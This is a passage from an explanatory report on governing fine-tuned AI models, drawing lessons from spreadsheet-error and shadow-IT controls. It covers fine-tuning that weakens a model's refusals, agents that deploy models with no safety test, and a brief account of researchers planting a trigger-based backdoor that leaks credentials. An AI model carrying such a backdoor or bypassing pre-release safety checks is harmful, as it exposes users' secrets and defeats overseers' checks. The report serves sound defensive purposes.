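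| Hugging Face's agent skill | None in the tutorial | The model goes to the user's account without a test |

These tests could miss a serious loss of safety. Microsoft's four categories don't include fraud or malware. The version of Llama 3.1 that Jan and colleagues trained on code might well have passed a test limited to those categories, because it still refused nearly all harmful writing requests, though it refused very few harmful coding requests. OpenAI's category for illegal acts could cover more of these coding requests, but the company doesn't publish its test questions or pass marks.

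Both companies also describe judging the fine-tuned model against fixed pass marks, not against the original model. A model could therefore lose much of its caution and still pass. Microsoft stores only whether the model is deployable, so a customer whose model passes won't learn how close it came to failing.

The advice to customers whose models fail isn't much use to a non-specialist either. In its sample message, Microsoft tells them to review their training data and resubmit the job, but if the data is harmless, they may find nothing to remove. OpenAI suggests adding training data in the categories the model failed, which requires some understanding of how safety training works.

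Automatic tests can also fail for technical reasons. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a forum user said that a model had failed OpenAI's test, although an earlier model trained on the same dataset with the same settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence. In *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, another user reported three jobs in which training finished but the refusal test crashed on every attempt. Blocking an untested model is safer, but a provider that does this too often will annoy its customers.

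It is also unclear how widely these tests apply. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Microsoft's page lists only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so it is unclear whether newer models get the same tests. Microsoft promised in a separate notice to keep training available for GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026. It describes no comparable test for Copilot Tuning.

Google and Amazon offer evaluations that customers can choose to run. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes automatic evaluation after training as a preview feature available in one region. AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job* explains that customers can evaluate a model by running a separate job. These options help only customers who already know what to test.

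OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations, but it scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on 30 November 2026 and recommended Promptfoo as a replacement. Customers would first have to set up a new system to run those evaluations.

Agents that run the whole training process could easily include a safety test, since they already write scripts and check results. The Hugging Face tutorial doesn't include one. The skills.sh listing *vertex tuning*, which instructs an agent to train models on Google's cloud, also appears to have none between training and release. The agent monitors the job and deploys the model once the job's status is "SUCCEEDED", which shows only that training finished.

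### Filters around the finished model

Content filters run while people use the model, and fine-tuning doesn't weaken them. Microsoft applies them by default to models that customers run through one of its hosted services. The filters work even if the user doesn't know about them, and they can block a harmful answer when every earlier safeguard has failed.

Filters may partly explain why the versions of GPT-4o-mini that Fraser and colleagues tested complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. But a filter can only block what it detects, and Microsoft's checks for four categories of harmful content, so it might not flag insecure code or bad financial advice. Some organizations can also get permission to change the filters, as Ayala's did.

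The Hugging Face agent can convert a finished model into a format that runs on the user's own computer, where filters on a provider's servers can't protect the people who use it. The agent would therefore need to test the model before handing it over.

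## Which controls worked for spreadsheets and shadow IT

When a fine-tuning tool's safeguards fall short, employers have to rely on their own checks. They have already spent decades trying to control spreadsheets and shadow IT, which is technology that staff use for work without the IT department's knowledge or approval.

Most advice on spreadsheet errors and shadow IT comes from experience and common sense, and some of it has failed when researchers tested it. Panko argues that companies should treat remedies for spreadsheet errors like medicines and reject them until rigorous tests show they are safe and effective. Few remedies would meet that standard. The table grades the main controls by the best evidence for each. Experiments rank highest because they can show that a control caused the improvement.

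| Control | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection by a team | Experiments | Groups of three found 83% of planted errors, individuals 63% |
| Error-finding software | Experiments and a large audit | From almost no errors to more than 80% |
| Advice on planning and design | Experiments with students | About 30% fewer errors in one, little or no effect in others |
| Public warnings | Before-and-after record | No measurable change |
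| Software that prevents a mistake | Direct tests of the software | Removes one type of error |
| Financial-control laws and bank rules | Case histories | Effect on error rates unknown |
| Company standards and in-house training | Opinion | Effect unknown |
| Bans on shadow IT and network monitoring | Case studies and opinion | Staff can get around both; effect unknown |
| Open management of staff-built tools | Case studies and opinion | Effect on errors and leaks unknown |

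### Inspection by one person or several

Software companies find many errors through code inspection, in which several people read a program line by line without running it. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) tried this on a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Sixty students inspected it alone, then again in 20 groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors on average and groups found 83%, with the largest gains on the hardest-to-find errors.

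If each student had an independent 63% chance of noticing each error, a group would miss only the errors that all three members missed. It would therefore find

1 − 0.37³ ≈ 95%

The groups fell short of this, probably because an error that fooled one student often fooled the others. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) note in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* that the groups tended just to pool the errors their members had already found. If so, three people could inspect a spreadsheet separately and combine their lists, which would be easier to arrange than a meeting.

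Even a good inspection misses some errors. A spreadsheet with 300 independent formulas and a 1% error rate has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Fixing 63% of the errors would lower that chance to 67%, and fixing 83% would lower it to 40%.

Inspection also takes time. Panko reports that software inspectors find fewer errors if they read more than about 100 lines an hour or work for much longer than an hour at a stretch. Nobody has established the right pace for spreadsheets, but half of those in the Dartmouth audit had fewer than about 200 original formulas. At 100 formulas an hour, three people could inspect a spreadsheet of that size in about six hours of combined work. Professional inspections take far longer, averaging about 50 hours per person for a team of three to five, according to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*.

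Groups can also build the spreadsheet together. Panko lists two experiments, which he ran with Halverson, that compared groups with individuals:

| Experiment | People per spreadsheet | Spreadsheets | With errors | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 | 42 | 79% | 5.6% |
| 1997 | 2 | 23 | 78% | 3.8% |
| 1997 | 4 | 11 | 64% | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 1 | 35 | 86% | 4.6% |
| 2000 | 3 | 15 | 27% | 1.0% |

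Working in pairs barely changed the share of spreadsheets with errors. Groups of three did much better, but there were only 15 of them, so the true benefit could be considerably smaller.

In 2000, Panko concluded that group inspection was the only technique experiments had shown to be effective. It still has the best evidence of any spreadsheet control, but most of that evidence comes from students checking small spreadsheets. In 2008, Powell and colleagues suggested that researchers follow a company as it introduced new inspection procedures, which would show whether inspection also works under deadlines and on colleagues' files.

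### Error-finding software

Because inspection is slow, some analysts have proposed using software instead. These programs flag cells that break a rule, such as a formula that refers to a blank cell. They also map each sheet, marking which cells contain labels, numbers, original formulas or copied formulas, so that a cell that breaks the pattern stands out.

Early tests of spreadsheet auditing software looked promising. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* describes a 2001 study by Nixon and O'Hara in which four tools found between 27% and 84% of the 17 errors in a company's spreadsheet. But Nixon had planted the errors, and he also ran most of the tools and judged whether each had succeeded.

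In 2004, Anderson compared how well 11 tools and 65 experienced spreadsheet users found 15 planted errors. The users found 37% on average and the tools 27%, but they tended to catch different kinds of errors, which suggests using both. The tools caught a number stored as text 82% of the time, compared with 15% for the users. When a formula covered the wrong range of cells, the users caught it 57% of the time and the tools 9%.

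Planted errors may not resemble the ones people really make, so Aurigemma and Panko used 44 spreadsheets that students had built from a written problem. These contained 97 natural errors. Other students, each inspecting one spreadsheet, found 56% of the errors. Five more students, who already knew where the errors were, ran two tools and judged whether each tool had usefully flagged each error. They recorded five successes in 970 chances (0.5%). A later journal article, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014), called the tools' performance "very poor for every category of spreadsheet errors".

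The Dartmouth audit seems to show the opposite. According to Powell and colleagues, auditors following its 11-step protocol found 44% of the 483 errors with the maps, 37% with automated tests and 18% by reading formulas.

These results conflict less than they appear to. The Dartmouth percentages are shares of the errors that the auditors found, and nobody knows how many they missed. The auditors also used the software first, so it was credited with errors that a reader might have found anyway. More than a third of the errors they found were numbers typed into formulas, which software can easily spot. In the student spreadsheets, 84% of the errors were planning mistakes. If someone misunderstands the problem and enters a consistent formula, a program may find nothing unusual to flag. Aurigemma and Panko also didn't test the maps, which were the most productive method at Dartmouth.

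False alarms are another problem. In the Dartmouth audit, one program raised 62,719 flags, about 1,250 per spreadsheet, and 90% of them were on cells without errors. It also missed 64% of the cells that the auditors judged faulty. Trained auditors could work through the list, but an office worker would probably give up. Some rules were much more reliable than others. The auditors agreed with 90% of the flags for references to blank cells. A tool for non-specialists might do better with a few rules like this one than with 25 rules of mixed quality.

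Error-checking software can do harm if people trust it too much. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors* cites an experiment in which students who used a grammar checker wrote less grammatical papers than students who didn't, because they often took its bad advice. Error-checking software is worth running before people inspect a spreadsheet, but the evidence doesn't support using it instead of human inspection.

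### Training, design rules and locked cells

Companies often respond to errors with training or a list of good practices. Powell and colleagues reviewed the few experiments on such advice. The most encouraging was by Kruck, who gave students written guidance on planning a spreadsheet, simplifying its formulas or testing it. Students who received one of these made an average of 4.2 to 4.6 errors, depending on the kind of guidance, compared with 6.4 for those who received none.

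Other results were weaker. Janvrin and Morrison taught students a structured design method, which cut errors in formulas linking different sheets from 10% to 7%. In a second study, the method again reduced linking errors but not other types. Purser and Chadwick taught people about different kinds of spreadsheet error and then asked them to find some. After the teaching, people spotted more bad practices but fewer wrong numbers, perhaps because they were looking for too many things at once.

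One of the most common spreadsheet rules is to put all the inputs in a separate section. In an unpublished study, Panko found almost no difference in error rates between spreadsheets that followed it and those that didn't. He also suggests that the rule could make errors harder to find, because an inspector has to look in two places to follow a calculation.

Well-organized spreadsheets tend to have fewer errors. In Kruck's experiment, an expert rated each spreadsheet's design, and the best-rated ones averaged four errors, compared with 24 for the worst. But careful people probably produce both tidy layouts and correct formulas, so this doesn't prove that requiring everyone to use a tidy layout would reduce errors.

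Locked cells need less evidence because it is obvious how they work. Users sometimes type a number over a formula without realizing it was there. The result may be right that day and wrong the next time someone uses the file. One survey at an Australian mining company found this mistake in about 30% of spreadsheets. Excel lets the builder lock every cell except the inputs, which prevents the mistake unless someone removes the lock. Yet the surveys Panko cites found locked cells in at most half of spreadsheets.

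All these experiments tested individuals over a short period. Employers most need to know whether in-house training or a company-wide standard reduces errors in the spreadsheets people use at work. Both are popular, but neither had been tested for this when Powell and colleagues published their review in 2008.

### Financial-control laws and bank rules

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires a listed company's management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion. The act doesn't mention spreadsheets, but Panko (2006), in *Compliance–Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*, cites surveys in which at least 80% of firms used them in financial reporting. Some companies feared liability and looked up the research on spreadsheet errors.

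It is much less clear that the law reduced those errors. Six years later, a review by Powell and colleagues still listed the effect of spreadsheet standards as a question for future research. A section 404 audit wouldn't measure that effect either, because the auditor examines whether the company has suitable controls and follows them, not what share of its formulas are wrong.

Banks face more specific rules. Under SS1/23, a policy in force since May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority expects certain banks to keep an inventory of their models, sort them into tiers by risk, and have people who didn't build a model check it. A senior manager should be accountable for the whole system. A spreadsheet can fall under these rules if it functions as a model.

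Sorting by risk is sensible, since no organization can inspect everything thoroughly. British tax inspectors did something similar with small businesses' spreadsheets. According to Powell and colleagues, an inspector could stop early if errors seemed unlikely or unimportant, or if a full audit would cost too much. But banks don't routinely publish their models' error rates, so outsiders can't easily tell whether SS1/23 has made those models more accurate.

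The "London Whale" affair at JPMorgan shows how such a review can fail. The "Whale" was a trader in the bank's London office whose unit lost more than $6 billion in 2012. US regulators had issued guidance on model risk in 2011, and the bank had a separate group for reviewing models. In January 2012, that group approved a new model for estimating how much the unit could lose in a day.

According to the bank's later inquiry, the reviewers knew that copying the model's data by hand was prone to error, but they approved the model on the understanding that the unit would automate the process. The unit had still not automated it when the losses mounted.

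The spreadsheet divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. This halved every result and made the market look less volatile than it was. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. A reviewer who worked out a single row by hand could have caught the error.

The estimated risk fell by about half when the bank adopted the new model, which brought the unit back within its limits. The unit therefore had a strong reason to want the model approved quickly and little reason to question the result. A correct spreadsheet might not have prevented the losses, because they came from the trades and this formula was only one of the model's faults. The case shows that a bank can approve a model even after a review identifies a real weakness, if nobody has to fix the weakness first.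 One famous failure can't show how often model reviews succeed.

### Gene names and the limits of warnings

By default, Excel turns gene symbols such as SEPT2 and MARCH1 into dates, 2-Sep and 1-Mar, without notifying the user. Researchers described the problem in 2004. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reported errors in about a fifth of the papers with Excel gene lists in 18 journals, and drew wide attention to the problem in the technology press and on social media.

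This gave researchers a rare chance to measure whether a warning works. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) scanned genomics papers from before and after the warning and found 11,117 with Excel gene lists. The table shows the share of those papers that had errors.

| 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.1% | 32.9% | 29.8% | 31.2% | 28.1% | 32.4% | 31.4% |

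Excluding 2016, the rate was 31.8% before the warning and 30.8% after it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both rates are higher than in the 2016 paper because the new scan covered more journals and recognized another form of the error, in which the date has become a five-digit number, so they don't mean that the problem got worse.

Peer review didn't catch these errors either. They appeared in 44% of the relevant papers in *Nature* and 53% of those in *Cell*. The researchers suspect the rates are this high because papers in prestigious journals have more and longer gene lists. Someone who knows about the problem can easily check a list by sorting the column, which brings any dates to the top, but authors, reviewers and editors all have to remember to do it.

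Some spreadsheet programs don't convert gene names to dates. Researchers tried opening a file of gene names, pasting the names in and typing them. Excel and Google Sheets converted them to dates every time, while LibreOffice and Gnumeric never did. People who use LibreOffice or Gnumeric are protected even if they have never heard of the problem.

The committee that names human genes changed the names instead. It renamed 27 genes in about a year, according to the Progress Educational Trust. SEPT1, for example, became SEPTIN1. This protects Excel users too, but only for the renamed genes. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 gene names across animals, plants, fungi and other organisms that Excel still turned into dates. Language settings cause further errors. In one paper, TAMM41 had apparently become "Jan-41" because the Finnish word for January is *tammikuu*.

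In 2023, Microsoft added an option to turn off the conversion, but Excel still converts the data by default, as the blogger jpluimers (2023) pointed out. A scientist has to know about the problem and find the setting, so the option has much the same weakness as a warning.

The 2021 study ended too soon to measure the effect of the new names. R-bloggers' *Gene names, data corruption and Excel* (2021) notes that Ziemann's group had begun publishing monthly reports, which could eventually provide a comparison. There is good evidence that the warning failed and that safer software prevents the error when people use it, but no one has yet measured how much the changes reduced errors in published papers.

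### Why staff go around the IT department

Shadow IT ranges from a personal file-sharing account to a database that a whole department depends on. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 publications on it. The most common explanations were that official systems didn't do what staff needed and that the IT department didn't understand the business. Each appeared in 41% of the publications, while 21% mentioned slow IT departments, some of which demanded extensive paperwork even for small pilot projects.

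These percentages show how often researchers discussed a cause, not how often it leads to shadow IT. But they are consistent with the idea that staff who use shadow IT are trying to do their jobs. At one company, sales representatives and engineers had a web platform, built without the IT department, that handled drawings, schedules and calculations for customers' orders. Simply shutting down a tool like that would also remove something useful.

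Technology has made shadow IT easier. Haag and Eckhardt, information-systems researchers cited in the review, note that cloud software is simpler to distribute. Low-code platforms also let staff build applications with little programming.

Many employees may not know they are breaking a rule. The review cites a study in which 80% of those who violated IT standards were unaware of it. Business managers may also worry less than IT managers about security. In another study, all ten IT managers interviewed raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers did. The sample is too small to generalize from, but it suggests one reason warnings from the IT department can seem exaggerated to everyone else.

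Shadow IT is still dangerous, and an IT department can't assess the security of a system it doesn't know about. Shadow IT also often depends on one or two employees, and if they leave without writing anything down, their colleagues may be unable to keep it running.

### Bans, monitoring and approved alternatives

Klotz and colleagues conclude that a complete ban on unapproved technology is unreasonable, because it would sacrifice the benefits and could discourage motivated staff. They accept that a ban may make sense for critical processes or in heavily regulated businesses. They base this judgment mainly on interviews and case studies, and their review describes no study that measured shadow IT use before and after a ban.

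A ban also works only if staff know about it, so some organizations add training. That seems worthwhile if most offenders don't know the rules, but there is little evidence that it helps. The review cites one study suggesting that people who become more aware of the risks may keep using shadow IT anyway.

IT departments can find tools that staff haven't reported by monitoring the network, scanning computers for installed software, looking through help-desk requests or asking employees directly. Each method can miss some tools, for example because staff bypass technical monitoring or answer a survey dishonestly. Offering support may encourage staff to report their tools, because someone whose home-made database keeps crashing has a reason to ask for help.

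A network log can show that an employee uses a service, but not whether the results are good. The review gives no figures on how much shadow IT organizations find through monitoring or whether finding it prevents harm.

Haag and colleagues concluded that improving an official system would probably not stop people from using alternatives. They compared people who used a shadow system with people who didn't, and found that both groups considered the official system equally useful. But the comparison covered only one standard of official software, so it can't show what would happen if that software became much better. An approved alternative might also succeed for reasons other than usefulness, such as being quicker to obtain.

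### Bringing hidden tools into the open

An organization can keep a shadow IT system by turning it into business-managed IT, which a business unit runs openly under agreed rules. *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT* (Kopper, Fürstenau and colleagues, 2018) developed this distinction for systems that had started in secret and later become part of formal IT management. The software may stay the same, but the IT department now knows it exists and can help manage it.

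In the process Klotz and colleagues describe, the organization first sorts the tools it has found, for example by how critical they are, how well they are built and how many people use them. It then decides whether to keep each one. It might shut down a tool that is too risky or can't be adapted, and replace it with something safer.

If the organization keeps the tool, it must decide who is responsible for it. The IT department might take over a critical system, while a business unit keeps a small one that needs specialist knowledge. They can also share the work, for example by having the business unit design the application while the IT department supplies the platform and checks security and privacy. Naming an owner for each tool would make this arrangement clearer and reduce the chance that the tool is neglected when its builder leaves.

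Keeping a list of the tools staff build, and reviewing most closely those that could do the most damage, is more promising than a ban because it gives staff a reason to report their tools. But someone must maintain the list, review the tools and settle disputes about who is responsible. If registering a small tool takes months, staff will have the same reason to hide it as before.

Specific methods for managing known tools appeared in 33% of the reviewed publications up to 2015 and 68% of the later ones. This reflects growing interest among researchers but doesn't prove that the methods work. Only five of the 107 publications used experiments, and at least one of those studied how far people trust data from shadow IT rather than testing a control. The review's discussion of bans, awareness training, monitoring, risk tiers and shared responsibility reports no measured reduction in errors,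 security breaches or data leaks for any of them.

### Unapproved AI at work

Estimates of how common shadow IT is vary so much that they are hard to use as a baseline. Klotz and colleagues report that 80% of employees use unapproved software, but they cite an article on a trade website. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of 67 studies, gives 30% to 40% before the pandemic and 41% in 2022, with a projection of 75% by 2027. The 2022 figure, which the review describes as an increase, is barely above the top of the earlier range, and the projection would require a much faster rise than those figures show.

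AI chatbots have made unapproved technology even easier to use, because an employee needs only a web browser and a free account. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into free public tools. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own work.

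KPMG sells advice on managing AI, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, although the university's involvement makes the survey more credible than a typical vendor's. People may also underreport behaviour that could get them into trouble. The survey covers AI use in general, so these figures don't show how many employees had fine-tuned a model.

Only 40% of the employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so many employers could start by telling staff what they may use. The history of gene-name errors in spreadsheets suggests that an announcement alone would probably change little.

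## Which of these controls carry over to fine-tuned models

Inspection by several people has the best experimental support of any spreadsheet control, but it is the hardest to apply to a fine-tuned model. It depends on inspectors being able to read the formula in each cell, and no reviewer can point to the numbers in a model's file that made it stop refusing harmful requests. Some other controls transfer better, and fine-tuning allows a kind of test that spreadsheet auditors seldom had.

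### How the two kinds of error differ

| | Spreadsheet error | Safety regression |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One cell, or copies of it | Spread across the weights |
| Cause | Usually a mistake by the builder | Sometimes correct examples and normal settings |
| What goes wrong | A result the builder wanted | Answers to requests the maker never considered |
| What a reviewer can read | Every formula | The training examples and the model's answers |
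| What a reviewer can compare it with | Often nothing | The original model |

Careful people make fewer errors in spreadsheets, but someone who fine-tunes a model can check every example, follow the recommended settings and still weaken the model's refusals. Telling staff to take more care won't help much unless they also know what to test. Knowing the job doesn't help much either. A sales manager checking a commission spreadsheet has some idea of what the figures should be, but an HR analyst fine-tuning a leave-policy assistant has no reason to wonder how it would answer a request for malware.

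Reading the training examples can still turn up wrong answers and personal information, even though it can't show that the model is safe.

Having the original model to compare against makes up for some of this. Spreadsheet auditors rarely had a correct version, and Lukasik had to rebuild two spreadsheets in other software to get one. With a fine-tuned model, a tester can send the same requests to both versions and look only at the answers that changed. Suppose the new model complies with nine requests that the original refused, and refuses one that the original answered. If fine-tuning had no effect and chance changes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

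The original model can be a poor standard, though. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) tested an Nvidia model on 260 requests to profile people, for example by flagging which job candidates were probably foreign-born. The model declined 8% of them before Scale AI gave it extra safety training and 59% afterwards, although these are a vendor's results for its own service. A fine-tuned version that declined 8% would match the original and still be unfit for recruitment, so an employer also needs a minimum standard.

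The tester also has to use the settings that staff will use. Another Nvidia model in the same tests, with the same weights, had a risk score of 25.8 when it reasoned before answering and 56.4 when it didn't (lower is better).

### Inventory

An inventory of fine-tuned models would record the base model, training data, settings, users and latest test results for each one. Copilot Tuning does part of this automatically. Microsoft's administrator guide describes a central portal that lists every tuned agent in the organization, so nobody has to remember to register them, as they would with a spreadsheet. Administrators can block an agent immediately or delete it, which also deletes the fine-tuned model and the copy of the documents used to train it.

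The portal covers only agents made with Microsoft's tool, and during the preview an organization needed at least 5,000 Copilot licences to use that tool. A smaller company whose analyst fine-tunes a downloaded model has to keep its own list and rely on the analyst to report the model.

Microsoft's guide also contradicts itself about whether turning off tuning for the whole organization stops people from using existing tuned agents. One passage says it does, but a table and a later passage say those agents keep working. An administrator who discovers an unsafe agent should therefore block that agent directly.

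For models from outside the company, the inventory also needs to record where they came from. In October 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. It groups 30 types of risk under five headings: bias, harmful content, cybersecurity, data protection and the way people interact with AI (Markovic, 2026, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*). The two companies warn that fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections without affecting its performance on tasks.

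The guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior". A publisher can cryptographically sign a model file so that the recipient can confirm that nobody has altered it since. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. Behavioural tests can't replace this check. Researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model, so that the model handed over a project's credentials when its input contained a particular trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger would be unlikely to find the backdoor.

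A signature doesn't show that a model is safe, since a publisher can sign a model that has accidentally lost its refusals. But an employer could adapt the idea for its own models by recording a digital fingerprint of the exact file that passed a safety test. Retraining the model changes the fingerprint, so the employer will know that the old result no longer applies.

### Named owners and risk tiers

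The owner of a fine-tuned model would retest it after each change, handle complaints and decide when to withdraw it. In an older version of Copilot Tuning, Microsoft limited each organization to ten model makers and recommended starting with one or two. An administrator could know all of them by name. The later default let every licensed user tune a model, so an administrator could no longer be expected to know every maker.

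The evidence for naming owners comes from case studies of shadow IT, where tools often became unusable after their builders left. It should apply to fine-tuned models too, because they are even harder for a successor to understand than a home-made database. However, owners who don't know that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals won't look for the problem, so their duties have to include running a specific test for it.

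Risk tiers also carry over well, since the potential damage depends largely on how people use the model. A model that reformats meeting notes for three colleagues needs less scrutiny than one that advises customers or can send email by itself. Training set size is a poor basis for these tiers, because 100 harmless examples have been enough to make a model comply with requests it previously refused.

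Tiers fail when a model's use changes without any change to the model itself. The owner of a Copilot agent can change who has access to it at any time, so an assistant approved for three people could reach the whole company without any retraining. Organizations should review an agent again whenever its audience changes.

*Control 1.16*, part of an unofficial governance framework for financial firms, applies American bank guidance on model risk to Copilot Tuning. It recommends a written business reason for each request and a quarterly review of tuned agents. For regulated firms, it adds a log of who requested and approved each agent. These are sensible ways to track models, but none of the listed checks compares an agent's refusals with the original model's, so a bank could complete every step and still miss a safety regression. The framework also describes tuning as off by default, whereas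 Microsoft's guide says it is on for eligible organizations, so administrators should check the setting.

### Independent testing

Independent testing means that someone other than the maker runs the safety test and reads the answers. This matters more for models than for spreadsheets, because a maker who knows the test questions can train the model to refuse those exact questions. The model would then pass without becoming much safer. The tester should keep some questions private and replace them from time to time.

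There is unusually direct evidence that giving a model the same requests before and after fine-tuning can detect safety losses, because researchers found nearly all the losses in the experiments this way. It is much less certain that employers will use this method regularly.

Ready-made tests could help. Nvidia announced a set of tools called Model Risk Bench on 1 December 2026, according to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. It includes risk definitions, tests and training methods to reduce the risks, after which the developer retests the model. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes it as an open suite linked to the October guidance. It is aimed at developers and companies, so an HR analyst would probably need help to run it.

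Any employer could pair test requests the way Scale AI does. Each request that a model should refuse is matched with a similar one that it should answer, such as ranking candidates by interview score without guessing where they were born, so a model can't pass by refusing everything. The Nvidia model that declined more profiling requests after its extra training still completed 99.8% of the legitimate versions.

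Testers also need the authority to stop a release. JPMorgan's reviewers approved a risk model despite a weakness they knew about. An employer could avoid this by releasing a model only if it passes its tests, as OpenAI and Microsoft do with their automatic checks.

### Safe defaults and approved alternatives

The gene-name episode is the best argument for safe defaults, because spreadsheet programs that didn't convert gene names to dates protected people who had never heard of the problem. An equivalent fine-tuning tool would start with a low learning rate and compare the finished model with the original before releasing it. The analogy is imperfect because users lose nothing when a gene name is left alone, but a low learning rate can reduce the task score, which gives them a reason to raise it.

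Microsoft lets administrators restrict tuning to selected people. Anyone else can then request access within the tool by giving a business reason, and the administrator can grant it temporarily or indefinitely. A company that wants to start cautiously could restrict access from the first day, before staff have built anything they would resent losing.

An approved alternative might be a company tuning service with these safeguards built in. For many jobs, a model with good instructions and access to the right documents might be enough without fine-tuning. The case studies of shadow IT suggest that staff go around official systems that are slow or don't meet their needs, so the alternative has to be quick as well as safe. Copilot Tuning's licence threshold excluded smaller organizations, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Companies can still download models and run them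 themselves, but *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley, lists access controls, monitoring and protection against inappropriate content among the duties that then pass to them.

### Bans and private laptops

Copilot Tuning lets administrators prohibit open-source base models, even for staff who have permission to tune. This control applies only inside Microsoft's tool, so it can't stop an employee from downloading a small model at home and training it on a laptop. That model won't appear in the employer's portal, the file may never cross the employer's network, and only the employee can block or delete it.

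RAND, a research organization, lists keeping weights on servers instead of local devices as a security control. This is meant to prevent theft and tampering, but it would also help an employer know which version people are using. It only works for models the employer already knows about, and deleting the official version doesn't remove copies people have made elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warns that harmful capabilities in open-weight models can spread "rapidly and irreversibly".

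A narrower ban would be easier to enforce. An employer can't see what people train at home, but it controls its customer website, email system and personnel database. It could ban connections to these systems from any model that isn't in the inventory. It could also forbid staff to train models on particular data, such as medical or disciplinary records. An employee could still paste a private model's answer into an email, but the ban on connections would keep the model from acting in those systems by itself.

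### Retirement dates

Providers eventually withdraw the models they host, which ends the use of any fine-tuned version, whereas a spreadsheet can stay in use for years because nothing forces anyone to replace it. In a notice republished as itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft gave customers from 30 April to 30 May 2026 to test a newer Claude model before it automatically switched their Copilot Studio agents. The switch could be delayed once, by 30 days. Switching a fine-tuned model is harder because its LoRA matrices fit only the model they were trained on, so the owner has to train and test a new version.

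Employers can also set their own retirement dates for models. Reworked, a trade publication, includes retirement criteria in its account of the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. For a fine-tuned model, these might include a change in the policies it was trained on, the departure of its owner or a failed retest. There is little evidence that retirement dates prevent harm, but the rationale is that when nobody maintains a model, its answers about the job gradually become wrong and people stop testing it.

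Microsoft keeps a copy of the training documents while a Copilot Tuning agent is active, for at most two years, and deletes it with the agent. This is good for privacy, but an employer that receives a complaint after retiring an agent could no longer examine the model or its data, so it should keep the test results and a description of the data. If a model is on a private laptop, the employer can ask for it to be retired by a set date but can't enforce this.

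### An HR assistant from request to retirement

Suppose an HR analyst wants an assistant that answers staff questions about leave, pay and grievances in the department's usual style. She has 800 past answers and a tool with administrator controls like those in Copilot Tuning.

Her request names her as the owner, gives the business reason and proposes a one-year limit. The administrator points out that leave rules change often, so the assistant should look up the current rules and be fine-tuned only for style. The company puts the assistant in its middle risk tier because employees may ask about harassment or illness. Microsoft recommends that HR assistants have an escalation path for mistakes, so the analyst adds a way to reach a person.

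Two colleagues then read the examples and correct outdated answers. They also remove names and case details, because a model can reveal them to people who were never allowed to see the source. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* calls this a critical risk of fine-tuning on sensitive internal data. Microsoft's rules against data leaks won't prevent every leak here, because rules applied to the original documents don't cover the copy used for training.

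After training, someone in another department tests the new assistant against an untuned one built from the same template. He uses 100 requests that an HR assistant should refuse, including some about fraud and malware, and 100 legitimate requests that resemble them. The results might look like this:

| | Original | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 96 of 100 | 84 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
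| Legitimate requests answered | 90 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern in the first version is realistic. The analyst would see only that the assistant had become more helpful. The tester sees that it now complies with 13 requests the original refused and refuses just one the original answered, so he blocks its release.

The analyst adds 40 examples of suitable refusals, equal to 5% of her data, and trains again. This time the tester includes some new requests, in case the assistant has only learned the old ones. The second version passes. The company records that version's fingerprint and releases it to one office before the rest.

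Four months later, a manager asks to use the assistant to rank job applicants. The weights have not changed, but this use would move the assistant into the highest tier. Microsoft also does not support it, because the company excludes uses with consequential effects on people's "life opportunities". The administrator refuses the request. By the end of the year, HR has rewritten its policies, so the analyst deletes the assistant and keeps the test record.

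Every step in this example could happen with existing tools, but Microsoft has paused the version of Copilot Tuning that had these controls, and it is unclear how many of them the replacement will include. The example also depends on the analyst asking permission, since none of these checks would have taken place if she had trained a model at home.

### Who is legally responsible after fine-tuning

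The European Union's AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", generally the company that develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name. A customer who fine-tunes a model can become the provider under either of two sets of rules.

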